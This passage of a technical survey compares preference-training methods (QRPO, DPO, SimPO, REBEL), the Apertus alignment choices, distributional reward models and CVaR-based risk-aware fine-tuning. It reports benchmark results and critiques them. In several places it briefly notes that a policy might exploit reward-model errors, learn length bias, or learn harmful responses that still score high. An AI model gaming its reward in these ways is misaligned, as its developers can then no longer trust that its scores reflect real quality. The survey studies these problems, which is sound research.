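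With Llama, every method more than doubled the starting model's length-controlled score, so the choice of method mattered much less than doing some preference training. QRPO scored highest on both datasets, with a large lead over DPO on UltraFeedback and a small lead over SimPO on both. With Mistral, QRPO led SimPO by 0.4 points on Magpie-Air and tied with SimPO and DPO on UltraFeedback. DPO's raw win rate with Mistral was two or three points higher than QRPO's on both datasets, a difference roughly the size of the sampling error.

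The other measure of chat quality, the ArmoRM score, is less independent because ArmoRM also supplied the rewards for QRPO and REBEL, labelled nearly all the pairs for DPO and SimPO, and was used to choose the checkpoints. A policy that had learned to exploit ArmoRM's mistakes would do well at every stage. QRPO still didn't have the highest raw score in any of the four combinations. SimPO did on Llama and DPO did on Mistral, mostly by tiny margins. When Matrenok and colleagues adjusted the scores for length, QRPO came first on Llama only.

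The results only weakly support their explanation that QRPO does well because absolute rewards carry more information than preferences. REBEL uses the full size of the reward gap, which DPO ignores, yet it scored lower than DPO in three of the four combinations and matched it in the other. QRPO's best result, on Magpie-Air, used a single reference reward per prompt, which recorded only whether each response was at least as good as one random sample from the reference policy. The advantage may instead come from the comparison with the reference policy, or from having a separate target for each response. None of the rival methods used ranks, so the experiments can't distinguish between these two explanations.

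### Whose responses the model learns from

The results also depended on where the training responses came from. When the starting model generated them, DPO reached a higher raw ArmoRM score than QRPO in all eight comparisons on Mistral (four ways of preparing the data, on two datasets). On Llama, DPO won four, QRPO won three, and they tied once. In two of the Mistral settings with UltraFeedback, the best QRPO checkpoint was the one from before training, so none of the nine runs in either setting improved the model.

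The likely cause is that one or three reference rewards per chat prompt are too few for QRPO to perform best on the model's own responses.

Matrenok and colleagues varied the number of reference rewards for Llama on Magpie-Air and found that the best source of responses also depended on β. With β = 0.1 and at least a moderate number of reference rewards, the model's own responses gave better results than the dataset's. With β = 0.003, the dataset's responses gave the highest reward of all, and the model's own came close only with many reference rewards. Large training pipelines tend to resemble the first case. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3 with DPO at β = 0.1 over several rounds, sampling new responses each time. QRPO could be used in such a pipeline, but its best benchmark scores come from the second case.

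### Results on coding

Programming problems should suit QRPO because the reward, the share of a problem's tests that a program passes, is a meaningful number. DPO gets the same label from a pair of programs that pass 90% and 10% of the tests as from a pair that pass 51% and 50%. Matrenok and colleagues trained the Llama model on about 2,600 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. They sampled 20 programs per problem, grouped them into ten random pairs, and used the scores of the same 20 programs as QRPO's reference rewards.

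| Method | Average share of tests passed, final test | Same, on the problems used to choose the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.9% | 20.6% |
| QRPO | 32.7% | 31.6% |
| DPO | 30.2% | 31.7% |
| REBEL | 26.1% | 30.1% |
| SimPO | 22.3% | 28.0% |

QRPO's 2.5-point lead over DPO is weak evidence that it is better. The final test had only about 110 problems, so completely solving three more would produce about the same gap. DPO and QRPO were level on the other half of the held-out problems, which was used to choose the checkpoints. REBEL and SimPO dropped by four and nearly six points respectively from that half to the final test, which suggests how unstable scores on such small samples are. REBEL's result again fits poorly with the argument from information, since REBEL had access to the exact difference in pass rates and still did worse than DPO.

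SimPO's poor result is easier to explain. Averaging over tokens corrects for long-winded chat answers, and there is no reason it should help a program pass its tests.

### Does QRPO reduce length bias?

Preference training often makes models wordier, partly because judges and reward models give longer answers higher scores. Matrenok and colleagues claim that QRPO is less prone to this. To measure it, they computed the policy's implied reward, β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), for each trained model's answers to test prompts. They then plotted this reward against how long each answer was relative to the reference policy's answers to the same prompt. For Llama on Magpie-Air, the implied reward rose with length under DPO and SimPO, but not under QRPO or REBEL. SimPO's answers were shorter than DPO's on average, but its implied reward rose just as steeply with length.

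This shows that QRPO's policy doesn't favour its longer answers over its shorter ones, but its answers could still be long overall, since a model could write at great length on every prompt and still produce a flat line. The Llama model trained with QRPO on UltraFeedback seems to be such a case. Its raw win rate is 65.6% and its length-controlled win rate is 49.8%, by far the largest gap in the table. The other three methods had lower raw win rates than length-controlled ones in that setting. An 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to have given better answers than GPT-4 Turbo two-thirds of the time, and length appears to account for much of the raw score.

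The way Matrenok and colleagues chose this model may have contributed. To calculate a length-adjusted ArmoRM score, they fit a straight line to reward against length across a model's own answers, then remove the effect of length. For this model, the adjustment raised the score from 0.1504 to 0.1556. If its answers were much longer than the reference policy's, as the AlpacaEval figures suggest, the line must slope downwards, meaning that ArmoRM tended to give its longer answers lower scores. The adjusted score would then be an estimate of what the model might have earned with shorter answers. Two other QRPO checkpoints had slightly higher raw scores on the validation prompts, but Matrenok and colleagues used the adjusted score to choose.

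On Magpie-Air, how QRPO compared with DPO depended on the model. For Llama, the gap between raw and length-controlled win rates was about six points under both methods. For Mistral, it was two points under QRPO and nearly eight under DPO.

Matrenok and colleagues conjecture that ArmoRM's scores, which its developers designed to resist length bias, lose this property when DPO and SimPO turn them into preferences. But QRPO with one reference reward also turns each score into a yes or no, and they found no slope in that setting. A difference in loss functions fits the results equally well. QRPO and REBEL use a squared loss, which gives the policy a finite target, so training stops changing the policy once it reaches that target. The logistic loss of DPO and SimPO keeps falling as the gap between the two responses widens, so even a weak correlation between length and preference can have a growing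 effect on the policy.

### Missing comparisons

The experiments don't include PPO or GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a popular successor to PPO that samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. This is a serious gap, because the case for QRPO is that it can use absolute rewards, as PPO and GRPO do, without having to sample responses throughout training. Matrenok and colleagues list the comparison with GRPO as an open question.

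The QRPO experiments also left out the two closest alternatives that learn from single responses. DRO uses the same regression as QRPO but trains a second network to estimate the partition function. The researchers excluded it because it is more complex than the other methods and has no public implementation. KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad, and they excluded it because earlier experiments had found it weaker than DPO and SimPO.

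### The Apertus models

The Apertus project tested QRPO at a larger scale. All three inventors of QRPO worked on the first release, so the test isn't independent, but the developers did compare it with DPO before choosing. *Apertus*, the 2025 report, gives the reasons for considering QRPO: it can train on a fixed dataset, it uses absolute rewards, and it needs only a ranking of responses, which can come from a reward model, people or an AI judge. A reward model scored the answers to about 380,000 ordinary prompts. For another 73,000 on controversial subjects, a language model rated how well each answer followed a charter of principles written for the project. Because the project converted both sets of scores to ranks, their scales didn't have to match.

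The developers modified QRPO by dividing β by the number of tokens in the response, |y|, everywhere it appears in the loss, including in Z. They set β to 5, which gave an average β/|y| of about 0.03. With this change, a response's target log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), averaged over its tokens, is

(q − threshold)/β

where the threshold is (β/|y|) log Z, the rank above which a response should become more likely. Without the division by length, a long response and a short one with the same rank have the same total target, so each token of the long one has to change less. The threshold now depends on length, however. It is 0.85 for a response of 100 tokens and 0.97 for one of 1,000, so a response with a rank of 0.9 should become more likely if it is short and less likely if it is long.

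*Apertus* describes the change to Z as keeping the partition function correct. This is strictly true only if rank and length are unrelated. If the longer answers to a prompt tend to rank higher, the target probabilities no longer add up to one.

*Apertus* reports that length normalisation improved both QRPO and DPO. The two methods did about equally well on the 8-billion-parameter model, and QRPO did better on the 70-billion-parameter model, so the developers chose length-normalised QRPO for both. The paper gives no scores for these comparisons, so readers can't judge how large QRPO's advantage was.

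The choice of training data may explain why the methods were so close at the smaller size. For each prompt, the developers picked one response that scored higher than all ten reference responses and one that scored below the references' 20th percentile. The first has a quantile reward of 1 and the second 0.2 or less, so QRPO got little more information from the quantile rewards than DPO got from the labels "chosen" and "rejected". The data included no pairs of two excellent responses, which the two methods treat differently.

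Later Apertus models used DPO. In May 2026 the project released version 1.1, models with up to 4 billion parameters that were trained to imitate the original 8-billion-parameter model. *LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues, 2026) describes their alignment only as "a simplified DPO" setup. Apertus 1.5 followed in October, again in 8- and 70-billion-parameter sizes. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes its alignment in detail but doesn't mention QRPO there or give a reason for dropping it.

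The new recipe relies mainly on online DPO, in which the current policy generates several responses to each prompt, a judge model scores them, and the best and worst become a training pair. The 70-billion-parameter model first went through ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset. Preference training raised the average score on the project's development benchmarks from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger. Wanting to train on fresh responses can't fully explain the switch to online DPO, since QRPO can in principle use them too.

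Xu and colleagues do provide an indirect comparison. While searching for good DPO settings, they ran DPO on the original 8-billion model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, and listed the results beside those of the finished 2025 model, which QRPO had aligned:

| Model | Average of 16 benchmarks | AlpacaEval | IFEval (following instructions) | GSM8K (school maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 47.8 | 5.1 | 60.1 | 56.6 |
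| 2025 release, with QRPO | 51.0 | 12.9 | 68.4 | 62.6 |
| Best standard DPO | 51.9 | 37.7 | 58.0 | 67.3 |
| Best length-normalised DPO | 53.4 | 30.2 | 64.1 | 68.8 |

These results don't show that DPO is the better algorithm. The DPO runs used newer data, with responses from 24 models and scores from a much larger judge. The DPO figures are the best of many runs, selected using these same benchmarks, while the QRPO model had additional training on controversial subjects. Nearly half of the QRPO model's deficit against the best DPO run comes from AlpacaEval, and the QRPO model was better at following instructions. The table does confirm that length normalisation helps DPO.

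The new data also greatly limit QRPO's supposed advantage, because the pairs are so lopsided that the preference labels convey nearly everything the scores do. Each pair in the fixed dataset consists of the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 24 models' responses. On a scale from 1 to 5, 87% of the preferred responses scored at least 4.9 and 97% of the rejected ones scored below 2.

DPO still caused problems at 70 billion parameters, the size at which QRPO had done better in the 2025 tests. When Xu and colleagues applied the best online settings from the small model to the original 70-billion-parameter model, its average response shrank from 280 tokens to 160 and its coding score fell from 60.5 to 44.3. A lower learning rate and a larger β avoided this damage. The 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus 1.5 was already writing short answers before preference training, so it first went through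 DPO on the fixed dataset, which raised its average response from 253 tokens to 501.

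## Reward models that predict a distribution for each response

A quantile reward compares a response with other responses, so it can't show whether people agree about that response. Distributional reward models are meant to capture this disagreement, a form of aleatoric uncertainty, by predicting a distribution of scores for each response. Some of them also use quantiles, but to describe how judgements of a single response vary rather than how responses to a single prompt vary, as in QRPO.

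### Quantile regression

Suppose ten people rate a response out of 10. Four give it a 2 and six give it a 9, so the mean is 6.2. A second response gets eight 6s and two 7s, also averaging 6.2. A model trained in the usual way, by minimising squared error, learns to predict the mean, so it gives both responses the same score.

Quantile regression learns quantiles by using a lopsided loss, called the pinball loss. For the quantile at level τ (a number between 0 and 1), the loss for one rating is

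τ · (rating − prediction) if the rating is higher than the prediction

(1 − τ) · (prediction − rating) if it is lower

At τ = 0.1, predicting a point too high costs nine times as much as predicting a point too low, so the best prediction is a low one. For the first response, a prediction of 2 has a total loss of 4.2 over the ten ratings, while the mean of 6.2 has a loss of 16.8 and a prediction of 9 has a loss of 25.2. At τ = 0.9 the order reverses, and 9 is best. Between 2 and 9, raising the prediction by one point changes the total loss by 4(1 − τ) − 6τ, or 4 − 10τ. This is positive when τ is below 0.4 and negative when it is above, so the estimated quantile jumps from 2 to 9 at exactly the level where the ratings split:

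| | Mean | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.7 | τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split response | 6.2 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Agreed response | 6.2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

Few datasets have ten ratings per response. A reward model is usually trained on one label per response and has to estimate the quantiles from the labels of responses it treats as similar. The predicted spread therefore combines disagreement between raters, wrong labels, and real differences in quality that the model doesn't detect.

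### The Quantile Reward Model

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) applied this loss to language models. The Quantile Reward Model (QRM) starts from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that other researchers had trained as a Bradley–Terry reward model. Dorka froze this backbone, using it only to convert text into lists of numbers, and trained two small components on top of it.

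The first component is trained on eight datasets to predict 19 attributes of a response, such as helpfulness, honesty and code readability, which the datasets score separately. For each attribute, 19 linear models predict the quantiles at levels 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.95, so there are 361 models in all. The second component, a gating network, uses the prompt to assign each attribute a weight, and the weights sum to one. QRM's overall quantile at each level is the weighted sum of the attributes' quantiles at that level. Dorka trained the gating network by applying the Bradley–Terry loss to the average of the 19 overall quantiles, which serves as an ordinary reward.

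QRM takes a weighted sum of the attributes' quantiles, which does not produce a mixture distribution, although Dorka calls it one. Suppose everyone rates an answer 9 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness, and each attribute has a weight of one half. A mixture would have peaks at 2 and 9, while the weighted sum is 5.5 at every quantile level, though the average reward is the same. QRM can therefore represent disagreement about a single attribute but not conflict between attributes.

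RewardBench, released in 2024, tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. Dorka reported these results, in per cent:

| Model | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRM | 91.2 | 97.2 | 78.5 | 91.1 | 98.0 |
| ArmoRM | 90.8 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 |
| Bradley–Terry backbone | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |

ArmoRM is the model most similar to QRM. It also combines attribute scores with a gating network, but it predicts one number per attribute instead of a distribution. ArmoRM still achieves nearly all of QRM's gain over the backbone. QRM's 0.4-point lead comes from Chat Hard, where it got about eight more of the 456 pairs right, and QRM did worse than ArmoRM on safety.

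Dorka suspects that QRM scored higher because it handles conflicting annotations better. The benchmark result is very weak evidence for this, because a lead of eight pairs could easily be chance and Dorka didn't add noise to the training labels or compare cleaner and noisier datasets.

The proposed mechanism is also doubtful, because averaging the quantiles almost recovers the mean. If everyone would give a response a 9 but 12% of its labels are wrongly set to 2, the mean label is 8.16 and the average of QRM's 19 quantiles would be 8.26. The training data also contain little open disagreement between people. GPT-4 supplied the scores in UltraFeedback, the largest of the eight datasets, and Dorka leaves training on raw, conflicting annotations to future work.

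### Risk-aware training

The better case for QRM is that a developer can use the whole distribution in training. Dorka replaced the average reward with the utility

E[−exp(−λr)]

where E is the average over the predicted distribution and λ sets how heavily low scores count. In practice this means applying −exp(−λr) to each of the 19 quantiles and averaging. For the ratings above and λ = 0.5, the split response is worth as much as one that everyone rates 3.7, while the agreed response is worth as much as a unanimous 6.2. A policy trained on this utility should avoid responses that a sizeable minority would hate.

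Dorka trained two Llama 3 policies on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant, using the average reward for one and the risk-aware utility for the other. The risk-aware policy had higher predicted quantiles at levels 0.05 to 0.25, and the two policies had similar average rewards.

Those figures come from QRM itself. They show that training a policy to raise QRM's lower quantiles does raise them, with little reduction in QRM's average. They don't show that people would find fewer of the responses terrible, since neither people nor a separate reward model judged them. The utility penalises disagreement about each response, whereas methods based on CVaR aim to reduce the share of bad responses that a policy writes.

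### Learning a distribution from comparisons

QRM needs datasets with attribute scores, but most preference data consist of comparisons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, had already tried to learn distributions from comparisons alone. Their concern was hidden context, which is anything that affects a judgement but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or instructions.

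They imagine a company whose chatbot advises students on university admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes, and mentioning the grant is worth −1 to them and 10 to everyone else. The average benefit of mentioning it is 1.2. But 80% of comparisons go against mentioning it, so a Bradley–Terry reward model gives an answer that mentions the grant a reward 1.39 lower than one that doesn't.

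Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this is how Bradley–Terry training works in general. With unlimited data and all pairs compared equally often, the learned rewards order responses by their Borda counts. The Borda count, a measure from voting theory, is the average probability that a response beats another one. It also equals the response's average rank across people, where a person's rank for a response is the share of alternatives they like less. The ordering in an ordinary reward model therefore already depends on ranks, much like a quantile reward, and not on how strongly people feel.

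The Borda count still ranks responses by average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that ignoring how strongly people hold their preferences also protects against a small group with extreme views. But annotators can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, as voters can in a Borda election.

Distributional preference learning (DPL) changes the reward model to predict a distribution. In the mean-and-variance version, each response has a normal distribution of scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ. When response a beats response b, the loss is

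−log Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²) )

where Φ is the normal CDF. The expression inside the logarithm is the chance that a random score for a is higher than a random score for b, and a larger spread pulls it towards one half. The categorical version gives each response a probability for every value on a fixed scale, then computes the same chance by adding up all pairs of values, with ties counting as half a win.

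Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL on HH-RLHF, in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They pooled the two sets of comparisons without labelling which was which, then estimated how much of the variation in scores came from differences between responses and how much from hidden context. With the mean-and-variance version of DPL, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data. DPL therefore detected the conflict in the combined data.

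They next gave the models prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, each with one safe and one harmful response. The table shows how often each model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response, and how often it agreed with annotators about which answer to an ordinary prompt was more helpful:

| Reward used | Preferred harmful response | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
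| Standard reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

This is better evidence than Dorka's experiment because the correct answers don't come from the model being tested. The benefit comes entirely from using a low quantile, since both DPL models did worse than the standard model when their average scores were used. But the test covers only choices between ready-made responses, and a policy in training might learn to produce harmful responses that score high even at the 0.01 quantile.

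### What binary labels can and cannot identify

Comparisons show, at best, how often each response beats each of the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from this information, and the chatbot example shows why. If the grant information were worth 2 to low-income students instead of 10, the average benefit of mentioning it would be −0.4 instead of 1.2. Every user would still vote the same way, so the comparison data would be identical.

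Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, that multiplying every mean and standard deviation in the mean-and-variance model by the same number leaves its predictions unchanged. The scale of its scores is therefore arbitrary, as is their zero point, and the size of a predicted spread can't be interpreted on its own. For example, means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 predict that the first response wins 76% of the time, and so do means of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 10.

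Comparisons can still show that one response is more divisive than another, if each is compared with several others and the assumption of normal distributions is roughly right. A divisive response wins some votes against much better responses and loses some against much worse ones. But careless votes in that response's comparisons would produce the same pattern.

When votes split evenly between two responses, DPL can't distinguish disagreement from indifference any better than the Bradley–Terry model can. Suppose everyone would score the first response 5. DPL's categorical loss is the same whether everyone would also score the second response 5, or half would score it 1 and half would score it 9.

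### Collecting more than comparisons

One remedy is to ask several people to judge each response on its own. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling*, designed the Distributional Preference Reward Model (DPRM) for such data. Each annotator puts a response into one of six categories, which combine three levels of helpfulness with harmless or harmful, and DPRM learns to predict the share of annotators who choose each category. The categories have rewards from 1 (helpful and harmless) to −3 (unhelpful and harmful).

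Cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting categories, ignores how far apart two categories are. Li and colleagues instead use an optimal transport loss, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn the prediction into the true distribution. Suppose 90% of people find a response helpful and harmless, and 10% find it somewhat helpful and harmless (reward 0.5). If DPRM puts that 10% in "unhelpful and harmless" (reward −1), the loss is 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15. If it puts the 10% in the worst category, the loss is 0.35. Oddly, confusing "unhelpful but harmless" with "helpful but harmful" adds nothing to the loss, because both have a reward of −1.

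Li and colleagues reduce DPRM's distribution to its average before running PPO, so the policy isn't trained on the distribution itself. A response that everyone finds unhelpful but harmless gets the same reward, −1, as one that half of people find ideal and the other half find both useless and harmful. They also had no real crowd data, so they used a commercial language model that adopted different personas in place of human annotators. Their work is best read as a design for learning from a crowd, and it provides little evidence about how real people disagree.

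Zhang and colleagues used real disagreements from the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets to test whether reward models could distinguish pairs of responses on which annotators strongly disagreed from pairs on which they agreed. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen disputed pair as more disputed than a randomly chosen undisputed one, so guessing gives 0.5. For models that give each response a single score, they treated a small gap between the two scores as a sign of disagreement.

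| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, all annotators' labels | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Mean-and-variance, DPL loss | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Mean-and-variance, graded labels | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Distribution over 1–5 ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

The DPL loss detected some disagreement but was far less accurate at predicting which response people preferred. The third model predicts a mean and variance, and also learns from the strength of each preference. A difference in scores of less than 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. These fixed cut-offs remove the ambiguity of scale, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten would now change the predicted share of ties.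 The model also accounts for people's tendency to judge similar responses similarly, whereas DPL treats the two scores as independent.

The model that learned directly from ratings of individual responses performed best, though its AUROC of 0.65 is still modest. Zhang and colleagues used it to check WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests scored by an AI judge. Of the 50 requests the model predicted would be most divisive, 21 raised the question of whether to comply or refuse, and the judge preferred the complying response in all 21.

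Fang and colleagues take a cheaper route, which is to add two yes-or-no labels per response, saying whether it clears a low bar and a high bar. Suppose 84% of people put a response above 4 and 50% put it above 7. If scores follow a normal distribution, 7 is the mean and 4 is one standard deviation below it, so the standard deviation is 3. If 99.9% put it above 4, the standard deviation would be 1. In general,

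σ = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

where t₁ and t₂ are the two bars and z₁ and z₂ are the numbers of standard deviations by which the mean exceeds them. Fang and colleagues prove that these two probabilities always determine both the mean and the spread.

In their experiments, adding a variance without the extra labels made little difference. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama trained on MultiPref, the RewardBench score was 71.7% for Bradley–Terry, 73.2% for the plain mean-and-variance model and 80.4% with the extra labels from one AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, the model with the extra labels scored 58.2%, slightly below Bradley–Terry's 59.3%. When trained on HelpSteer3, it beat Bradley–Terry by 4.4 points on RewardBench and 0.5 points on PPE-P.

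The extra labels came from AI judges or another reward model. The Bradley–Terry model was trained without them, so the improvement may come from the additional information rather than from modelling the variance. Each judge also gave only one score per response, so the labels contain no disagreement between people. The distributional model therefore learned to predict one judge's verdict, whereas the proof requires the share of people who would put a response above each bar.

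Fang and colleagues also used their models to train policies and to choose the best of several responses, and a larger reward model judged the results. Choosing by a low quantile gave better results than choosing by the mean. During PPO training, the scores of policies trained on the plain mean-and-variance model soon fell, while the scores of those trained with the extra labels did not. This test used a separate reward model for scoring, which Dorka's risk-aware test did not, but neither test used human judges.

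### Newer models and benchmarks

By 2025 the original RewardBench had become too easy to separate the best models. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, replaced it with 1,865 prompts, mostly with one correct and three incorrect responses, and scores fell by about 20 points. Their results include later versions of QRM and URM, a mean-and-variance model from 2024. The Skywork models in the table are ordinary reward models that output one number:

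| Model | Parameters | Output | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | Single score | 84.1 |
| QRM-Gemma-2 | 27 billion | Quantiles | 76.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2 | 27 billion | Single score | 75.8 |
| URM-Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | Mean and variance | 73.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | Single score | 73.1 |

The distributional models beat single-score models of the same size and generation by less than a point, and a newer single-score model beat them all by more than seven points. Their small advantage over comparable models isn't consistent. On MRMBench-Hard, which tests several dimensions of preference separately, *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) reports 63.4 for QRM-Gemma-2 and 67.7 for the second version of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2, although URM did better than either.

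Benchmark accuracy is also a poor guide to how useful a reward model is in training. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model scoring 72.9 on their benchmark produced a worse policy under PPO than one scoring 49.8. They attribute this to the higher-scoring model coming from a different base model than the policy.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison. Its model, OPRM, rates a response from 1 to 9, and the probabilities it gives to the nine digits form the distribution. Training on ordinary preference pairs raises the chance that a rating drawn from the preferred response's distribution is higher than one drawn from the other's. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2 on four benchmarks, ahead of GPT-4o at 71.3. When Chen and colleagues trained the same model with the Bradley–Terry loss, its scores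 were 1.1 to 2.1% lower. Only the loss changed, so this comparison is the best evidence that predicting a distribution improves accuracy.

OPRM can learn to predict a two-peaked distribution of scores for a response when people simply find it as good as the alternative. Its loss gives no credit for ties, so if votes split evenly between two responses, the loss is lower when the model predicts a fixed 5 for one and a mix of 1s and 9s for the other than when it predicts 5 for both. Two peaks are therefore not enough to show that people disagree, though Chen and colleagues suggest the distribution can reflect disagreement. Adding labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" for each response gave the scores a clearer absolute meaning. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy at assigning these levels fell from 10.6% to 5.2%.

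In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) returned to the pinball loss and started from the same backbone as Dorka. Their model, UARM, uses the median as the reward and the distance between a lower and an upper quantile as a measure of uncertainty. To calibrate this interval, they held back a fifth of the training data and chose how many neighbouring quantiles it should span so that it contained at least 90% of the held-back labels.

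Each method was then tested on the half of the test responses for which it estimated the least uncertainty. UARM's predictions explained 54% of the variation in ratings on HelpSteer and 79% on UltraFeedback, compared with 53% and 77% for the best alternatives. These gains are small, and the methods were scored on different sets of ratings. The abstract also claims less reward hacking and better-aligned policies, but the experiments include no policy training.

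Pan and colleagues treat a wide interval as a sign that the reward model's prediction is uncertain, which confuses disagreement among people with gaps in what the model has learned. A reward model can correctly predict that people will disagree about a response, and the interval should then be wide. For a response unlike anything in the training data, the interval may be narrow and wrong. The 90% guarantee holds only for responses similar to the held-back ones, and training moves the policy's responses away from those. Detecting gaps in what the model has learned requires other tools, such as the ensembles that *RewardUQ* compares.

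## Training against the worst responses

Most preference training aims at a high average reward, and an average can hide rare disasters. Suppose a steady policy earns a reward of 1 for half of its responses and 2 for the other half. A risky policy earns 2 for 95% of its responses, −3 for 4% and −28 for the remaining 1%. Both average 1.5, so an objective based on the average treats them as equally good. Statistics of the lower tail separate them:

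| Policy | Mean | 5% quantile | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky | 1.5 | −3 | −8 |

The 5% quantile is the upper limit of the worst 5% of scores, and conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of those scores. In every hundred responses from the risky policy, four of the worst five score −3 and one scores −28, so the CVaR is −8.

The 5% quantile does not depend on how bad the worst failures are. If the −28 were −1,000, the quantile would still be −3. It can also change sharply after a small improvement. If a quarter of the −3 responses improved to 2, failures would fall from 5% to 4% of responses and the quantile would rise to 2, while CVaR would rise only to −7.

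Both statistics describe the spread of rewards across the trained policy's own responses. QRPO also uses quantiles, but it maximises their average, so many good responses can still make up for a few terrible ones.

### Setting targets at chosen quantiles

*Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduced Quantile-Guided Alignment, which lets a user specify the improvement they want at any quantile of one reward or several at once. For example, a developer might want to raise the 5% quantile of a harmlessness reward and the median of a helpfulness reward. The method then runs standard RLHF with an augmented reward that enforces these targets.

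Several of the same researchers had already turned targets into rewards in Wang, Le and colleagues (2025), *MAP*, but for averages. *Human Value Alignment*, a set of course notes from their group, gives the mathematics. Among all policies whose average rewards reach the targets, MAP looks for the one closest to the reference policy in KL divergence. The solution has a familiar form:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(λ₁r₁(y) + λ₂r₂(y) + …) / Z

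The user chooses the targets, and a separate optimisation finds the weights λ that meet them. In one example, the target for each average was the 80% quantile of the original model's rewards, but the method still controls only the average.

The same formula can handle a target for a quantile, because such a target can be written as a target for an average. Suppose the risky policy is the reference policy, and the developer wants at most 1% of responses to score below 0. If each response counts as 1 when it scores at least 0 and as 0 otherwise, the target becomes an average of at least 0.99. The formula then adds a fixed bonus λ to the reward of every response that scores at least 0. Here a bonus of 1.65 is enough, since it multiplies the odds of scoring at least 0 by 5.2, from 95:5 to 99:1.

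This raises CVaR at 5% from −8 to 0. But one failure in five still scores −28, because the bonus doesn't distinguish a bad failure from a mild one. A second target at a lower bar would fix that, which is a good reason to let users set several targets. If a target pools all prompts, as MAP's do, a policy can also keep failures down to 1% overall and still fail every time on 1% of prompts.

On conversation and code-generation tasks, Wang and colleagues report that Quantile-Guided Alignment significantly improved the tails they targeted while maintaining overall performance.

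### Training on the worst fraction

CVaR needs only one setting, the fraction α of worst outcomes to average over. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, build on a 2024 method called risk-averse RLHF (RA-RLHF). It starts from the regularised reward,

g(y) = r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

whose average is the KL-regularised objective. RA-RLHF maximises the average of g over the worst fraction α of responses to each prompt, then averages over prompts. With α = 1, this is ordinary RLHF.

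CVaR is harder to optimise than a mean. Each response adds its probability times its reward to the mean, regardless of the other responses. But a response affects CVaR only if it is among the worst, which depends on all the others. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), who train models for best-of-N sampling in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, point out more generally that PPO and GRPO assume an objective that is linear in the policy's probabilities, so they must be modified to handle other objectives.

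RA-RLHF deals with this by ranking sampled responses and updating the policy on the low-reward ones. Liu and colleagues instead use a formula from finance:

CVaR = the maximum over η of [ η − (average of max(η − g, 0)) / α ]

Here η is a threshold, and max(η − g, 0) is how far a response falls short of it. For the risky policy's raw rewards with α = 0.05, a threshold of 2 gives an average shortfall of 0.5, so the expression equals 2 − 0.5/0.05 = −8, which is the correct value. Thresholds of 5 and −10 give lower values, −65 and −13.6.

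Once the threshold η is fixed, the objective is an ordinary average again. Every response above the threshold has the same value, and each point of shortfall below it lowers that value by 1/α. During training, a small network learns η for each prompt and risk level. It raises η when fewer than a fraction α of responses fall below the threshold and lowers η when more do, which amounts to quantile regression with the pinball loss.

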